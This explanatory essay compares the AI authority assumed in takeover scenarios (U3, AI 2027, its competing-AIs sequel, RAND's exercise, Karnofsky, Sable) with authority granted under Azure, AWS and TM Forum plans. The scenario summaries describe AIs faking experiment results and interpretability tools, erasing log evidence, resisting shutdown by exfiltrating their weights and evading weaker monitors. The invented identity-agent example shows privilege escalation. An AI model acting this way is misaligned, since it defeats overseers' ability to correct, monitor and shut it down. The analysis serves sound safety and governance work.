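# The authority AI takeover scenarios assume and the authority operators plan to give

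## What is operational authority, and how can two grants of it be compared?

Operational authority is what an AI system is both permitted and technically able to do to running systems without a person approving each action. Running systems are those that keep an organisation working, such as servers, networks, cloud accounts and, in some industries, the equipment behind a power grid or telephone network. Operators have long automated parts of managing these systems with scripts, which run the same steps whatever the circumstances. They now hand some of this work to agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools rather than only answering questions.

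Seizure scenarios and roadmaps differ widely on how much of this authority AI may come to hold. A seizure scenario is a worked-out story in which a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, gains control of computing, networks or infrastructure against its operators' wishes. By the end, the AI usually administers whole fleets of machines, survives attempts to remove it and has switched off human oversight. A roadmap is a published plan, maturity scale or forecast of how much operational work AI will take over, and by when. Under the roadmaps of telecom, IT and infrastructure operators, AI would mostly have authority over named tasks in one domain, and people could withdraw that authority. Comparing the two requires a common measure that fits the way organisations hand out access to machines.

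### What an agent does in operations

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes an agent as a language model joined to tools, outside data, a memory and a planning routine. These let the agent pursue a goal, such as keeping a server's downtime low, without a person directing every step. Some agents can also start other agents to handle parts of the job.

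Microsoft sells one for its Azure cloud, called the Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running). In Microsoft's example, an alarm goes off at 3:47 a.m. because a production service has filled 94% of its memory. The agent acknowledges the alarm, checks two hours of rising memory use, finds no recent software release that would explain it, and finds a record that a restart fixed the same fault before. It proposes a restart. Someone presses a button to approve, the service restarts, and memory use falls to 42%.

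Other jobs include resizing machines and tightening security settings. In principle, the agent can run nearly any command an administrator could type into Azure's command-line tool. Microsoft blocks deletions and all commands that involve the vault for passwords and keys. It does not block the command that assigns rights to other accounts, but whether that command succeeds depends on the rights of the agent's own account.

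The button in the 3:47 example appears because of a setting. Microsoft separates permissions, which determine whether the agent can reach a resource, from run modes, which determine whether it must ask first. In Review mode the agent proposes an action and waits for approval, while in Autonomous mode it acts and reports afterwards. The agent defaults to Review, but each incident response plan and scheduled task starts in Autonomous unless somebody changes it. Even in Review, only operations on Azure infrastructure need approval, so the agent can send emails and chat messages without it. An agent in Review mode therefore has almost no operational authority over servers, whatever its permissions, and changing one setting can give it a great deal.

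### How organisations grant access

An agent signs in through an account, much as an employee does. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes a typical setup. The agent gets a managed identity, which is an account for software, and an administrator attaches roles to it. Each role is a named set of permissions that applies within a scope, which can be a single resource, a group of resources, or a whole subscription containing many such groups. If nobody assigns a resource group, the account can do nothing.

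The administrator also picks a level, Reader or Privileged. A Reader-level agent that needs to change something must ask an administrator to lend it their rights for that one operation. But the standard set-up gives even a Reader-level agent a role that lets it close alerts and change monitoring settings across the entire subscription.

The agent proves that it is the account's rightful user by presenting a credential, which may be a key, a token or a certificate. Some credentials expire, while others work until someone cancels them. A stolen key is more useful to a thief if it never changes or if several agents share it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to replace long-lived credentials with ones that expire when the job is done, and to give each agent its own identity and keys.

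Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has gone further in this direction with its own operations agent. AWS's *What's new* records the arrival, in August 2026, of "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. AWS leaves the ones that create or modify resources off by default. A customer who turns them on registers a more powerful role for the agent, yet that role opens nothing by itself. Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* describes the mechanism from a practitioner's trial. Once an operator approves an operation, AWS issues temporary credentials with a second, narrower policy attached, and the agent can do only what both policies allow:

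effective permissions = role permissions ∩ session permissions

Approval of one firewall change buys one firewall change, however broad the role.

All of these devices serve the principle of *least privilege*, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as restricting the access of users, and of processes acting for them, to the minimum that their assigned tasks need. Applying it to a script is tedious but possible, since somebody can read the script and list what it accesses. Applying it to an agent is harder. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how to set least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. They posed this as an open question, and NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI abbreviates "super intelligence")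 still listed the project as soliciting comments in November 2026.

When operators misjudge how much authority an agent needs, they are likely to grant too much. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the hypothetical example of a patching agent with write access across the file systems of company devices. Somebody outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, even though patching doesn't require the power to delete logs.

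Some accounts matter far more than others because of what they administer. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* sorts an organisation's systems into planes. The data and workload plane holds business applications and data. The management plane holds the tools staff use to deploy and configure those applications at scale. The control plane governs access to everything, and it usually rests on the identity system, which stores every account and checks every sign-in. An intruder who takes over the control plane can often control the other planes indirectly. In a wider sense, the control plane covers all the systems that manage other systems: identity services, device management and cloud administration.

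### Authority and capability

None of this depends on how clever the agent is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, built a framework on that fact. While studying loss of control, they found no agreement among researchers on which AI capabilities could cause it, at what thresholds, or how several capabilities might combine. So they set aside an AI system's intrinsic properties, which are its capabilities (what it can do under ideal conditions) and its propensities (what it tends to do in real use), and looked at what people decide about the system from outside.

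The first element of their scheme is deployment context, which combines a use with a setting. An AI system that scans archive documents for an army and one that helps select targets for the same army share a setting, but only the second is a high-stakes deployment. Affordances are the means of acting available to the system, such as internet access, a command line or an email account. Permissions are authorisations to use those means for certain actions. An AI system may be able to reach a social media site and read it, yet lack permission to post there. It may also have permission to post but no access to the site, in which case it can't use the permission until it gains access.

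Affordances differ greatly in what they make possible. Email access lets an AI system write to people. Stix and colleagues point out that access to cloud account creation and credential management lets a system allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

The word "permission" is a weak point in the framework because it covers both technical barriers and instructions. An agent may lack permission to post because the site rejects its account or because its instructions forbid it, but only the site's rejection would stop an agent that tried. This is partly why the definition of operational authority requires technical ability as well as permission. The gap between an agent's written grant and what it can actually do is a large subject of its own.

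An AI system's authority can differ without any difference in its capability, as when the same model runs under two accounts with different permissions. Giving an account a stronger model leaves the grant unchanged, though the stronger model may find uses for it that nobody had in mind. An AI system that is good enough at breaking into computers can also acquire authority that no one gave it. Stix and colleagues concede that limits on affordances and permissions may not hold against much more advanced systems, which might persuade people to grant more or find a way around the limits. They expect society to eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", where an AI system has, or could get, enough access and capability to cause loss of control.

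Safety engineers also emphasize an AI system's surroundings, though through different reasoning. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as the failure of a control structure, in which a controller keeps a process within safe bounds. On this account, the whole system can become dangerous even if every AI component works exactly as its makers trained it to. If so, it is worth measuring what an AI system is connected to and who can intervene, even while its inner workings remain obscure.

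### Five dimensions

Authority, whether granted or seized, has at least five features that can vary independently. Unlike the others, revocability means less authority when there is more of it, because people can withdraw the authority more easily. The table therefore scores its opposite, persistence, which is the ability to keep access after the owner tries to remove it.

| Dimension | Low | Middle | High |
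|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: how many systems | One machine or a short named list | A whole service or department | All or nearly all of an organisation's machines |
| Depth: what it can do to them | Read | Change: restart, resize, reconfigure | Administer, and grant rights to others |
| Revocability, scored as persistence | Access expires by itself, or one step ends it at once | Access stands until someone removes it, and actions under way may finish | Access survives the owner's attempts to remove it |
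| Hold over oversight | No power over logs, monitors or off switches | Can close alerts or adjust some monitoring | Can delete logs, disable monitors or block a shutdown |
| Sector span | One domain in one organisation | Several organisations or domains in one sector | Several sectors, such as power, telecoms and finance |

Scores measure what the AI system could do before it needs another person's agreement. An operator approves each of AWS's directed actions, so they add nothing to an agent's depth. The rights that an administrator may lend to a Reader-level agent in Azure also add nothing.

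Reach and depth correspond to scope and role in ordinary access management. The top step of depth, control over rights themselves, deserves separate mention because security practitioners have long recognised that it differs from other rights. CSF Tools' *03.01.05*, a copy of a NIST requirement, counts establishing accounts, assigning privileges and choosing which events to audit among an organisation's security functions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want to ban agents outright from modifying their own privileges, and would let them delegate without prior approval only with an expiry timer and a record of who granted what to whom.

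Revocation means withdrawing authority so that the system can no longer act and any actions already under way stop. Cancelling a password does not always achieve this. Persistence here means keeping one's access, as it does in computer security. Stix and colleagues use the word differently, to mean how hard it is to interrupt the harm from an event.

Oversight needs its own row because an agent can gain some control over it with little depth elsewhere. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed these means of oversight: live monitoring, alerts, logs, and mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent. Each is a running system that somebody's account can change. The Azure agent at Reader level scores low on depth for most of what it sees but scores in the middle on this row.

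Sector span is easy to confuse with reach. AWS advertises that its agent can investigate incidents in Azure and in a customer's own data centre as well as in AWS. This lets the agent see more of one customer's machines, but it doesn't give an agent working for a bank access to a power company's systems.

### An invented example

Suppose a company runs 20,000 servers and uses two AI agents. The first may restart 40 of the servers, using a credential that expires after an hour. The second administers the company's identity system, where it creates accounts, assigns them to groups and sets the sign-in rules. Nobody approves either agent's individual actions.

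| Dimension | Restart agent | Identity agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Low: 40 of 20,000 servers, or 0.2% | High: every server that relies on the identity system |
| Depth | Middle, at the bottom of the band: it can restart and nothing else | High: it can grant rights to any account, including its own |
| Persistence | Low: access lapses within the hour | High: it can create spare accounts that outlive its own |
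| Hold over oversight | Low: no access to logs or monitors | High: it can give itself rights over both, and lock administrators out |
| Sector span | Low | Low |

The second agent's authority comes from other machines relying on the identity system to determine who is an administrator. If the agent creates an account and adds it to the group that administers servers, the servers will admit that account. The same two steps give it access to the log store. Further accounts made this way would still work after the company disabled the agent's own. Counting machines would miss this authority, because the identity system might run on only half a dozen servers, making the second agent appear to have less reach than the first.

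In the worst case, the restart agent can keep 40 servers down for an hour, or 40 server-hours. That could do harm if those servers run the payment system. The limit fails if a server doesn't come back up, because it stays down after the credential expires. It also fails if something renews the credential every hour without human review, because the credential is then effectively a standing one. But the agent gains no new powers during the hour.

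The two differ in kind on that last property. Let P₀ be the permissions an agent starts with, and let P* be P₀ plus every permission the agent could obtain by using P₀, then using the permissions it gains, and so on until it can gain no more. For the restart agent, P* = P₀. For the identity agent, P₀ is a short list of powers over accounts and groups, while P* includes every permission that the identity system governs.

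Enlarging the first grant does not turn it into the second. If the restart agent could restart all 20,000 servers, it could stop the company's business for an afternoon, but it still could not read a file, alter a log or extend its own credential. The company could also end its access by declining to issue another credential. The second grant does change in character when it is restricted. If a person must approve every addition to an administrators' group, and the agent cannot alter that rule, most of P* disappears. P* may also be smaller than it seems even without that rule, because a company can keep backups and emergency accounts outside the identity system. This is presumably why Microsoft writes that compromise of the control plane "often" gives control of the rest.

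The two agents score the same on sector span. The identity agent could take over every machine in its own company but would have no account at a nearby hospital.

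## What authority do seizure scenarios give the AI, and how does it get it?

An AI system in a seizure scenario can gain authority in two ways. Someone entitled to grant it authority may decide that the system can do more, or the system may take a power that nobody decided to give it. A person or committee that grants authority could have refused and may still be able to change their mind. When the system takes authority, preventing a takeover depends on technical barriers and on somebody noticing in time.

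Deceit makes the distinction between granted and seized authority a little less clear. An AI system might fake the test results that persuade a company to trust it. The authority it gains is still granted, because the company can withdraw it on learning the truth, as long as withdrawal still works by then.

Scenarios published since 2022 vary widely in how much of its authority the AI is given and how much it takes, but several start with an AI system working inside the company that built it.

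### Taking a company's data centres

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (Clymer, February 2025) follows a model called U3 at a fictional company, OpenEye. By October 2025, U3 writes almost all of OpenEye's code. Soon it runs most of its experiments without being asked, and employees skim at most 1% of them. U3 also does security work, reading every log and proposed code change and inspecting security camera footage. Copies of U3 monitor other copies for signs of treachery. OpenEye granted all of this authority for ordinary commercial reasons, as its closest rivals are only four to seven months behind.

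In March 2026, U3 starts taking authority that nobody approved. It corrupts OpenEye's own software, which gives it full control of the machines in the company's data centres and of any new machine onto which engineers load that software. The permissions OpenEye did approve lead directly to this. As with the identity agent in the invented example, a short list of permissions leads to a very long one, here because nearly every machine in the company runs code that U3 wrote.

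U3 estimates that removing it would take OpenEye nearly six months of human labour, though Clymer gives no calculation for the figure. OpenEye could do it but probably wouldn't, because its competitors would overtake it in the meantime. U3 therefore persists partly because of its engineering and partly because of how long the repair would take, and a company with a two-year lead might well accept the delay.

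Controlling the machines also lets U3 control what OpenEye's staff see. It sets the result of every experiment, making good methods for reading its thoughts look worthless and bad ones look like breakthroughs. Spies who believe they are stealing U3 take copies to data centres in Israel, China and Russia, where it behaves well and earns trust. People there then grant it some of its authority abroad, without knowing what they have. Other copies take remote jobs, trade and run scams, and spend the proceeds on computing hardware equal to about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

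In the story, the United States and China agree not to deploy AI much more capable than Nova, OpenEye's commercial assistant, except in the military and in some small research projects. OpenEye throttles Nova's speed and raises its abilities only as Washington allows. These policies limit the authority AI is granted, but they don't slow U3. In Clymer's telling, U3 has no time to let governments give it military roles or to let companies gradually reorganise the economy around it. Rival AI systems grow stronger every day, so U3 looks for a faster way to gain power. By early 2027 it has broken into government and military communications, tricked two great powers into a war, killed most of humanity and accepted the surrender of at least one state.

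Clymer calls the story a worst nightmare rather than a prediction. Halfway through, Clymer interrupts it to admit to being a 22-year-old programmer trying to guess how something vastly cleverer would behave, and says the guesses are "probably wildly off". The interruption comes where the source of U3's power changes. Everything up to the capture of the data centres follows from access the story has given U3. Nearly everything afterwards depends on U3 working at a hundred times the speed of human experts, and later a thousand, so a reader could find the capture of the data centres believable and still doubt the takeover of the planet.

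### Authority by committee vote

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, give their AI much the same starting job and have it take almost nothing. Their company is called OpenBrain. (They set the story in 2027 because they thought it the single likeliest year for such AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.)

OpenBrain hands over its work in stages. By June 2027, 250,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 write, test and release code, while human researchers mostly try to keep up with the results. Executives begin asking Agent-3 how to allocate resources. In September its successor, Agent-4, has "significant control" over the company's daily operation and runs its cybersecurity. Some copies watch the network for suspicious traffic, some try to break in, and others patch the holes those attempts expose. OpenBrain has good reason to give Agent-4 the security job,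 since it is better at hacking than any person and Chinese spies stole an earlier model in February.

Agent-3 watches Agent-4. It goes over every line of code and reports anything odd to people, but it is much less intelligent than the system it is checking. It also can't watch everything that happens inside Agent-4. Kokotajlo and colleagues work this out in a margin note. Suppose OpenBrain spends 1% of its computing power on monitoring and uses a cut-down monitor that costs a tenth as much to run as Agent-4. Then

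0.01 ÷ 0.10 = 0.10

and the monitor can follow one in ten of Agent-4's steps of computation.

In older takeover stories the AI often breaks out of its data centre. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider this possible but not the most likely route, because somebody would eventually notice and Agent-4 would lose more than it gained. If it stays in the data centre and seems loyal, OpenBrain will keep giving it responsibilities, including the design of its own successor. They admit they could be wrong, because an AI might find it hard to build a successor that shares its aims, a company in a race might respond weakly to an escape, and escaped copies could move faster without needing human approval.

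OpenBrain's tests then suggest that Agent-4 has been secretly sabotaging research into controlling AI, and the safety team asks the company to shelve it and go back to Agent-3. The decision goes to an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. They know that the evidence is circumstantial and that the leading Chinese company is two months behind. They vote 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

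The committee would have decided against continuing with Agent-4 if two members had voted the other way. *AI 2027* has a second ending in which OpenBrain does shut Agent-4 down, so Agent-4's authority in October 2027 is large but still revocable. The narrow lead over China tips the committee toward continuing, much as a narrow lead keeps OpenEye from cleaning its machines. If the rival were two years behind, the case for continuing would be much weaker.

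After the vote, Agent-4 designs Agent-5. Agent-5 shows the committee exactly the evidence the committee wants to see, including a fake tool for reading AI thoughts that passes every test and wrongly declares Agent-5's own thoughts harmless. The committee then gives Agent-5 more autonomy over areas that include power plants, data centres, product development and military research. It leaves the monitoring in place, but by then Agent-5 has designed much of the monitoring system, and Agent-2, which is three generations older, does most of the monitoring.

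According to a note for November 2027, Agent-5 has not compromised the data centre. It could show people false code but doesn't, because they might catch it. They can still read all the real code but can't understand it. In December Agent-5 could perhaps attempt a coup, but it judges this too risky because people could probably still "pull the plug". By mid-2028 it has complete control of OpenBrain's computing power and nearly complete autonomy. It still formally needs permission for high-level decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations, and the monitors no longer work against it.

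In AI 2027, no single event ends humans' ability to shut the AI down. AI 2027 says only that December was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of control. The most important change in the AI's authority happens between chapters, so the scenario gives little detail about how humans lose the power to revoke it. Dependence seems to be the main cause, since senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day and would find its loss crippling.

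From this point, people keep giving the AI more authority. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, both superpowers give their AI systems military roles without a human in the loop, and governments set up economic zones where AI plans production. This process resembles what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, except that a single hostile intention lies behind it. The AI, by then a joint successor to the American and Chinese systems, does not use force until 2030.

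According to AI 2027, the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many important people already want to believe that it is safe. The scenario's weak point is therefore its assumption that a committee with a written warning and a working off switch would behave as the one in the story does.

### Switched off twice

AI Futures Project, the organisation behind that scenario, later questioned whether Agent-4 would accept a shutdown so quietly. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the scenario by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind, and by having Agent-4 resist the shutdown.

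Agent-4 starts with the same security job. Evidence against it is piling up, and it knows that Chinese hackers often try to steal OpenBrain's models, so it lets the next attempt succeed and hides the traces. It needs no new permission for this, because it only has to fail at the job it already has. The hackers steal its weights, the numbers that make up the model and allow anyone with enough hardware to run it.

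At DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, an AI called Deep-1 already handles security, writes training code and picks the experiments. The staff ask it to learn what it can from the stolen model. Like the stolen model, Deep-1 is misaligned, and the two systems secretly start working together and embed themselves throughout the company.

Two owners then revoke Agent-4's authority. The American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3, the model from Elaris Labs, test each other for hidden aims. Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, so the results are unclear, but officials conclude that it is more likely than not misaligned. The President orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy. DeepCent, also nervous, freezes its own copies. Both shutdowns work on the machines they cover. But before the Chinese shutdown is complete, Agent-4 sends its weights to a few cloud providers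 and cryptocurrency farms elsewhere, and in November it publishes them.

U3 persists because it has infected the machines that its owner needs. Agent-4 persists because it no longer needs its owner's machines.

Agent-4 then seeks authority from other governments. It writes to political leaders in several dozen countries, offering to help them keep up with the United States and promising that they can see everything it does and switch it off at any time. Washington counters by offering a share of 15% of American AI computing power in return for inspections to check that nobody is running Agent-4. More than a dozen governments refuse the inspections and start Agent-4 on low-stakes tasks. As the threat of war grows, many put it in charge of targeting for drones and missiles. Where they don't, it gets the same power over weapons by breaking into military software and hiding a way back in.

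Even so, Agent-4 does not take over. In late November the two hostile systems put their chance of success at 10%, and neither has got into any country's nuclear command. In December they settle for a treaty that gives Agent-4 and Deep-2 (an upgraded Deep-1) a combined three quarters of the resources of space. Elara-3, which is loyal to its makers, will manage the rest for the United States and its allies.

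The scenario assumes that such a deal would hold, largely because peace was easier to model than world war. Its main author found it hard to say which would follow. The earlier steps don't depend on this assumption, but they require the theft to go unnoticed and over a dozen governments to host a system that Washington has publicly called dangerous.

### Starting after the seizure

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe a scenario that skips the acquisition of authority. They built the Robot Insurgency exercise at RAND, an American policy research organisation, to study how the US government would respond to a crisis. They ran it four times over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and was designed for 10 to 16 players, who acted as senior national security officials advising the President.

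The exercise has two turns. In the first, an unknown party has attacked vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through such systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

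In the first turn, the players argued mostly about who was responsible. An attack by China would be an act of war and might call for mobilisation in the Pacific, while a runaway AI would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, and the players saw no way to do both. Players in all four runs also wanted to shut down the affected systems selectively, but they thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. Private companies own the machines, many of which come from abroad, and a software switch might not work once an intruder controls the software. Some players therefore wanted physical switches built into the machines. In one run, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed to organise a response.

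The exercise includes no explanation of how the agents got in. Its designers set the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead, told players to assume roughly today's technology and vulnerabilities, and then supplied agents that had already spread around the world. That is a reasonable way to test a government, but it doesn't support the idea that AI could reach such a position, because the designers assumed that it had.

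The exercise does provide informed opinion on revocation, and that opinion was bleak, but it comes from a small, mixed group. Current or former government principals and staff filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts filled the other 33. One run had a single official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior.

### Seizing power with less help

Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could defeat humanity through numbers, even if they were no cleverer than people. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just trained one has enough hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky uses cost estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra and supposes that AI able to do a remote worker's job arrives around 2036. On those assumptions, its developer could run several hundred million copies for about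 a year, equivalent to some 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. If the copies earn money and buy more hardware, there will soon be more of them.

Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by unplugging servers, and says the AIs would need a "headquarters", property where they could operate safe from shutdown. They might recruit or threaten human allies, who would rent the buildings and servers in their own names. Or they might stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that they are earning money for the company while using its machines for themselves. In the second method, the company grants the computing power and the AI takes control of what the company sees, which is roughly U3's position after March 2026.

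Karnofsky expects companies to spread AI through the economy because it is profitable, with some systems perhaps operating vehicles, robots and military aircraft. But his argument doesn't strictly depend on this. He thinks a world that deployed AI sparingly might in many ways be more dangerous, because one AI system could copy itself widely and face little competition for server space. This conclusion is odd because it makes caution look risky. It also relies heavily on the AI being able to get onto machines nobody gave it, which a cautious world would try to prevent.

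The larger assumption is that the AI systems coordinate. Karnofsky stipulates at the start that they work together against humanity, and postpones explaining why. A balance of power between companies then doesn't help, because every company's AI is on the same side. Without coordination, several hundred million copies would not act as a single force. The competing-AIs scenario shows how much this assumption matters, because one loyal system with most of America's computing power is enough to make the others bargain.

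*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, emphasizes the AI's ability instead. Its central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that if people build superhuman AI, they will lose control of it by default. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* outlines the book's illustrative story, which begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training a reasoning model, Sable. Sable later escapes and gathers resources on machines that Galvanic does not run.

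AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares that scenario with its own retelling, describes Sable as having a long-term memory more like a person's and performing better the more machines it runs on at once. Each server Sable gains therefore makes it more capable and better placed to get the next, whereas the restart agent in the invented example gains only another server it can restart. AI in Context left the long-term memory out of its version for simplicity, and argues that the story doesn't need big technical breakthroughs, since more capable versions of existing AI might be enough.

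If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about ability, how much authority an AI is first given hardly matters. Stix and colleagues conceded that limits on affordances and permissions can fail against a sufficiently capable AI. The disagreement is over how large an advantage in ability the AI needs before they fail. Agent-4 is already superhuman at hacking and AI research, but AI 2027 still judges that it would do better to wait until it is given more authority.

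### Where the scenarios start and finish

The table scores the scenarios that describe the AI's position in enough detail. U3 and Agent-4 score in the middle on depth at the start because they write and repair software, and neither story mentions a power to grant rights. They also score in the middle on oversight because their security work covers some of the company's logs and monitoring, but other systems watch the two AIs.

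| Scenario and moment | Reach | Depth | Persistence | Hold over oversight | Sector span | How the AI got there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer: U3, late 2025 | High | Middle | Middle | Middle | Low | Granted |
| Clymer: U3, March 2026 | High | High | High | High | Low | Taken |
| Clymer: U3, from 2027 | High | High | High | High | High | Mostly taken |
| *AI 2027*: Agent-4, September 2027 | High | Middle | Middle | Middle | Low | Granted |
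| *AI 2027*: Agent-5, mid-2028 | High | High | High | High | High | Mostly granted, on false evidence |
| AI Futures Project: Agent-4, September 2027 | High | Middle | Middle | Middle | Low | Granted |
| AI Futures Project: Agent-4, December 2027 | High | High | High | Middle | High | Both |
| Smith and colleagues: agents in the second turn | High | High | High | Not described | High | Not described |
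| Karnofsky: wide deployment, before any revolt | High | Middle | Middle | Low | High | Granted |
| Karnofsky: wide deployment, after it | High | High | High | High | High | Taken |

The familiar complaint that these scenarios assume sweeping authority and then report that it ends badly applies fully only to the RAND exercise, where the agents are already everywhere when the players first hear of them. It applies partly to Karnofsky, whose main version has people installing AI across the whole economy before anything goes wrong. In the others, the AI has sweeping authority only at the end. U3, both versions of Agent-4 and Sable all begin inside one developer, with no authority over anybody else's power grid, bank or telephone network.

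U3 and Agent-4 start out working in few sectors, but they are already near the top of the scale for reach, and their work touches the systems that are supposed to keep them in check. It is therefore more accurate to criticize these scenarios for assuming one particular arrangement than for starting with modest authority. In that arrangement, a company puts its most capable model in charge of security, lets the same model write its code, and relies on copies of that model or weaker models to monitor it.

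The security job matters more in some scenarios than in others. In the competing-AIs scenario it is essential, since Agent-4 could not have let the thieves in from any other job. U3 uses it to keep other spies out until it wants to let one in, but gains control of the data centres through its work on the code. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the job could be almost entirely removed without changing the outcome. Agent-5 gains authority through useful research and political skill, so a rule keeping AI out of security work would not have blocked its main route to power.

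The scenarios also differ on when an AI system would seize authority instead of waiting to be given it. In each, the system has reason to act once waiting would leave it worse off. U3's rivals are growing more capable by the day, and the Agent-4 of 2026 is about to be removed from its role. In the original race ending, the committee votes the way Agent-4 wants and Agent-4 keeps being given more authority, so it can keep waiting.

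## How much authority do industry and government plans project?

Telephone and broadband companies have the most exact published scale for handing operations over to AI. TM Forum, an association of these companies and their suppliers, started a project on this in 2019. Its scale runs from Level 0, where people do everything that varies with circumstances, to Level 5, where the network runs itself. Plans for corporate IT and for power or water systems are less exact and mostly consist of default settings, survey forecasts and legal duties.

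### TM Forum's six levels

TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divides running a network into five functions. Four are noticing what is happening (awareness), working out why (analysis), choosing a response (decision) and carrying it out (execution). The fifth, intent, concerns the goal, such as keeping delays on a customer's connection under 15 milliseconds. A network's level depends on whether people, software or both perform each function.

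| Function | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | People | Both | Software | Software | Software | Software |
| Awareness | People | Both | Both | Software | Software | Software |
| Analysis | People | People | Both | Both | Software | Software |
| Decision | People | People | People | Both | Software | Software |
| Intent | People | People | People | People | Both | Software |
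| Where it applies | Not applicable | Select scenarios | Select scenarios | Select scenarios | Select scenarios | All scenarios |

Suppose calls start dropping around one mobile mast. At Level 2, software can reset the mast, but only if a person has chosen that remedy, perhaps by writing a fixed rule in advance. At Level 3, the software helps diagnose the fault and choose the remedy, and an engineer oversees the choice. At Level 4, the software finds the cause, then chooses and applies the remedy, while the engineer only sets the target for dropped calls. *Autonomous networks* (Webb and Bushaus, 2024) quotes Dave Milham, TM Forum's chief architect, describing the change as a move to "declarative, delegated autonomy, in which AI does the reasoning". "Declarative" means that people state the result they want but not the steps.

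The bottom row of the table limits all this. TM Forum defines a scenario as one flow of work in one part of the network, such as fault management on the radio access network (the masts and antennas that phones connect to). It lists eleven flows, including network planning, complaint handling and energy saving. If a network has six parts (radio access, fixed access, core, IP, optical transport and data centres), there are 11 × 6 = 66 possible scenarios. Some of these combinations mean little, since a customer's complaint may not belong to any one part, but the total shows roughly how much a single scenario leaves out.

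Operators choose which scenarios to automate by weighing cost, staffing, the effect on cybersecurity and technical feasibility. Under TM Forum's timetable, they focus on 20 scenarios from 2025 to 2027, then on a larger and more complex set from 2028 to 2030. A company that announces Level 4 has therefore usually automated only one or two of many scenarios. Telecoms Tech News (2026) points out that companies rarely specify the scenarios in their press releases.

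People keep some of the work even in a Level 4 scenario. In TM Forum's target for fault management, software fixes whatever it can remotely, but a person reviews certain repairs. Technicians still replace broken hardware, ideally in one visit with an AI assistant guiding them. Robots would in principle take over these visits at Level 5.

A narrow scenario can still cover many machines. Fault management on the radio network covers every mast a national operator owns, so an agent with only that job may have high reach. Its authority is limited mainly in depth, because it takes only a few kinds of action on those masts, and in sector span, because it works for one telephone company.

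The levels also leave out access rights, meaning what the agent's account can do. They record who makes each decision, much like the run mode of Microsoft's Azure agent, which determines whether the agent must ask before acting. The five functions would not distinguish an operator that gives its fault agent an hour's access to antenna settings from one that gives its agent a permanent administrator's password.

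### What NBN Co's agent may do

NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, received the country's first Level 4 validation from TM Forum in June 2026. According to Ericsson (2026), which supplied the system, the validation covers only service assurance for fixed wireless, which brings broadband by radio to an area with 800,000 homes and businesses.

The agent mainly deals with atmospheric ducting, a weather condition in which the air bends radio signals and slows people's connections. It turns a goal for service quality into tasks. It monitors the network, predicts where speeds will fall, estimates the effect on customers and works out which part of the network is responsible. It generates several remedies, evaluates them and applies one. If the remedy doesn't work, the system can reverse it automatically. TM Forum gave it the highest mark in all eight areas of the assessment,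 for a score of 4.0.

According to Ericsson, all of this happens without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". Ericsson doesn't say how many cases fall outside that flow or what happens to them, so humans could still be doing a good deal of the work. Telecoms Tech News suggests asking any operator that claims Level 4 how often such cases occur and who is on duty when they do.

If the agent's account gives it only the access its job requires, the worst it can do is disrupt broadband at up to 800,000 premises until the rollback works or an engineer steps in. That would be a serious outage, but the agent would have no path from antenna settings to NBN Co's staff accounts or to another company. Ericsson's announcement does not describe the account, its credentials or how to switch the agent off, so this limit on its access is an assumption.

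### How far operators have got

Telecoms Tech News reported that TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators by June 2026, or about 2.4 each, and that 81% of operators were aiming for Level 4 or above by 2030. Yet only 21% of respondents to a TM Forum survey put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. An operator can hold two Level 4 validations and still be at Level 2 overall.

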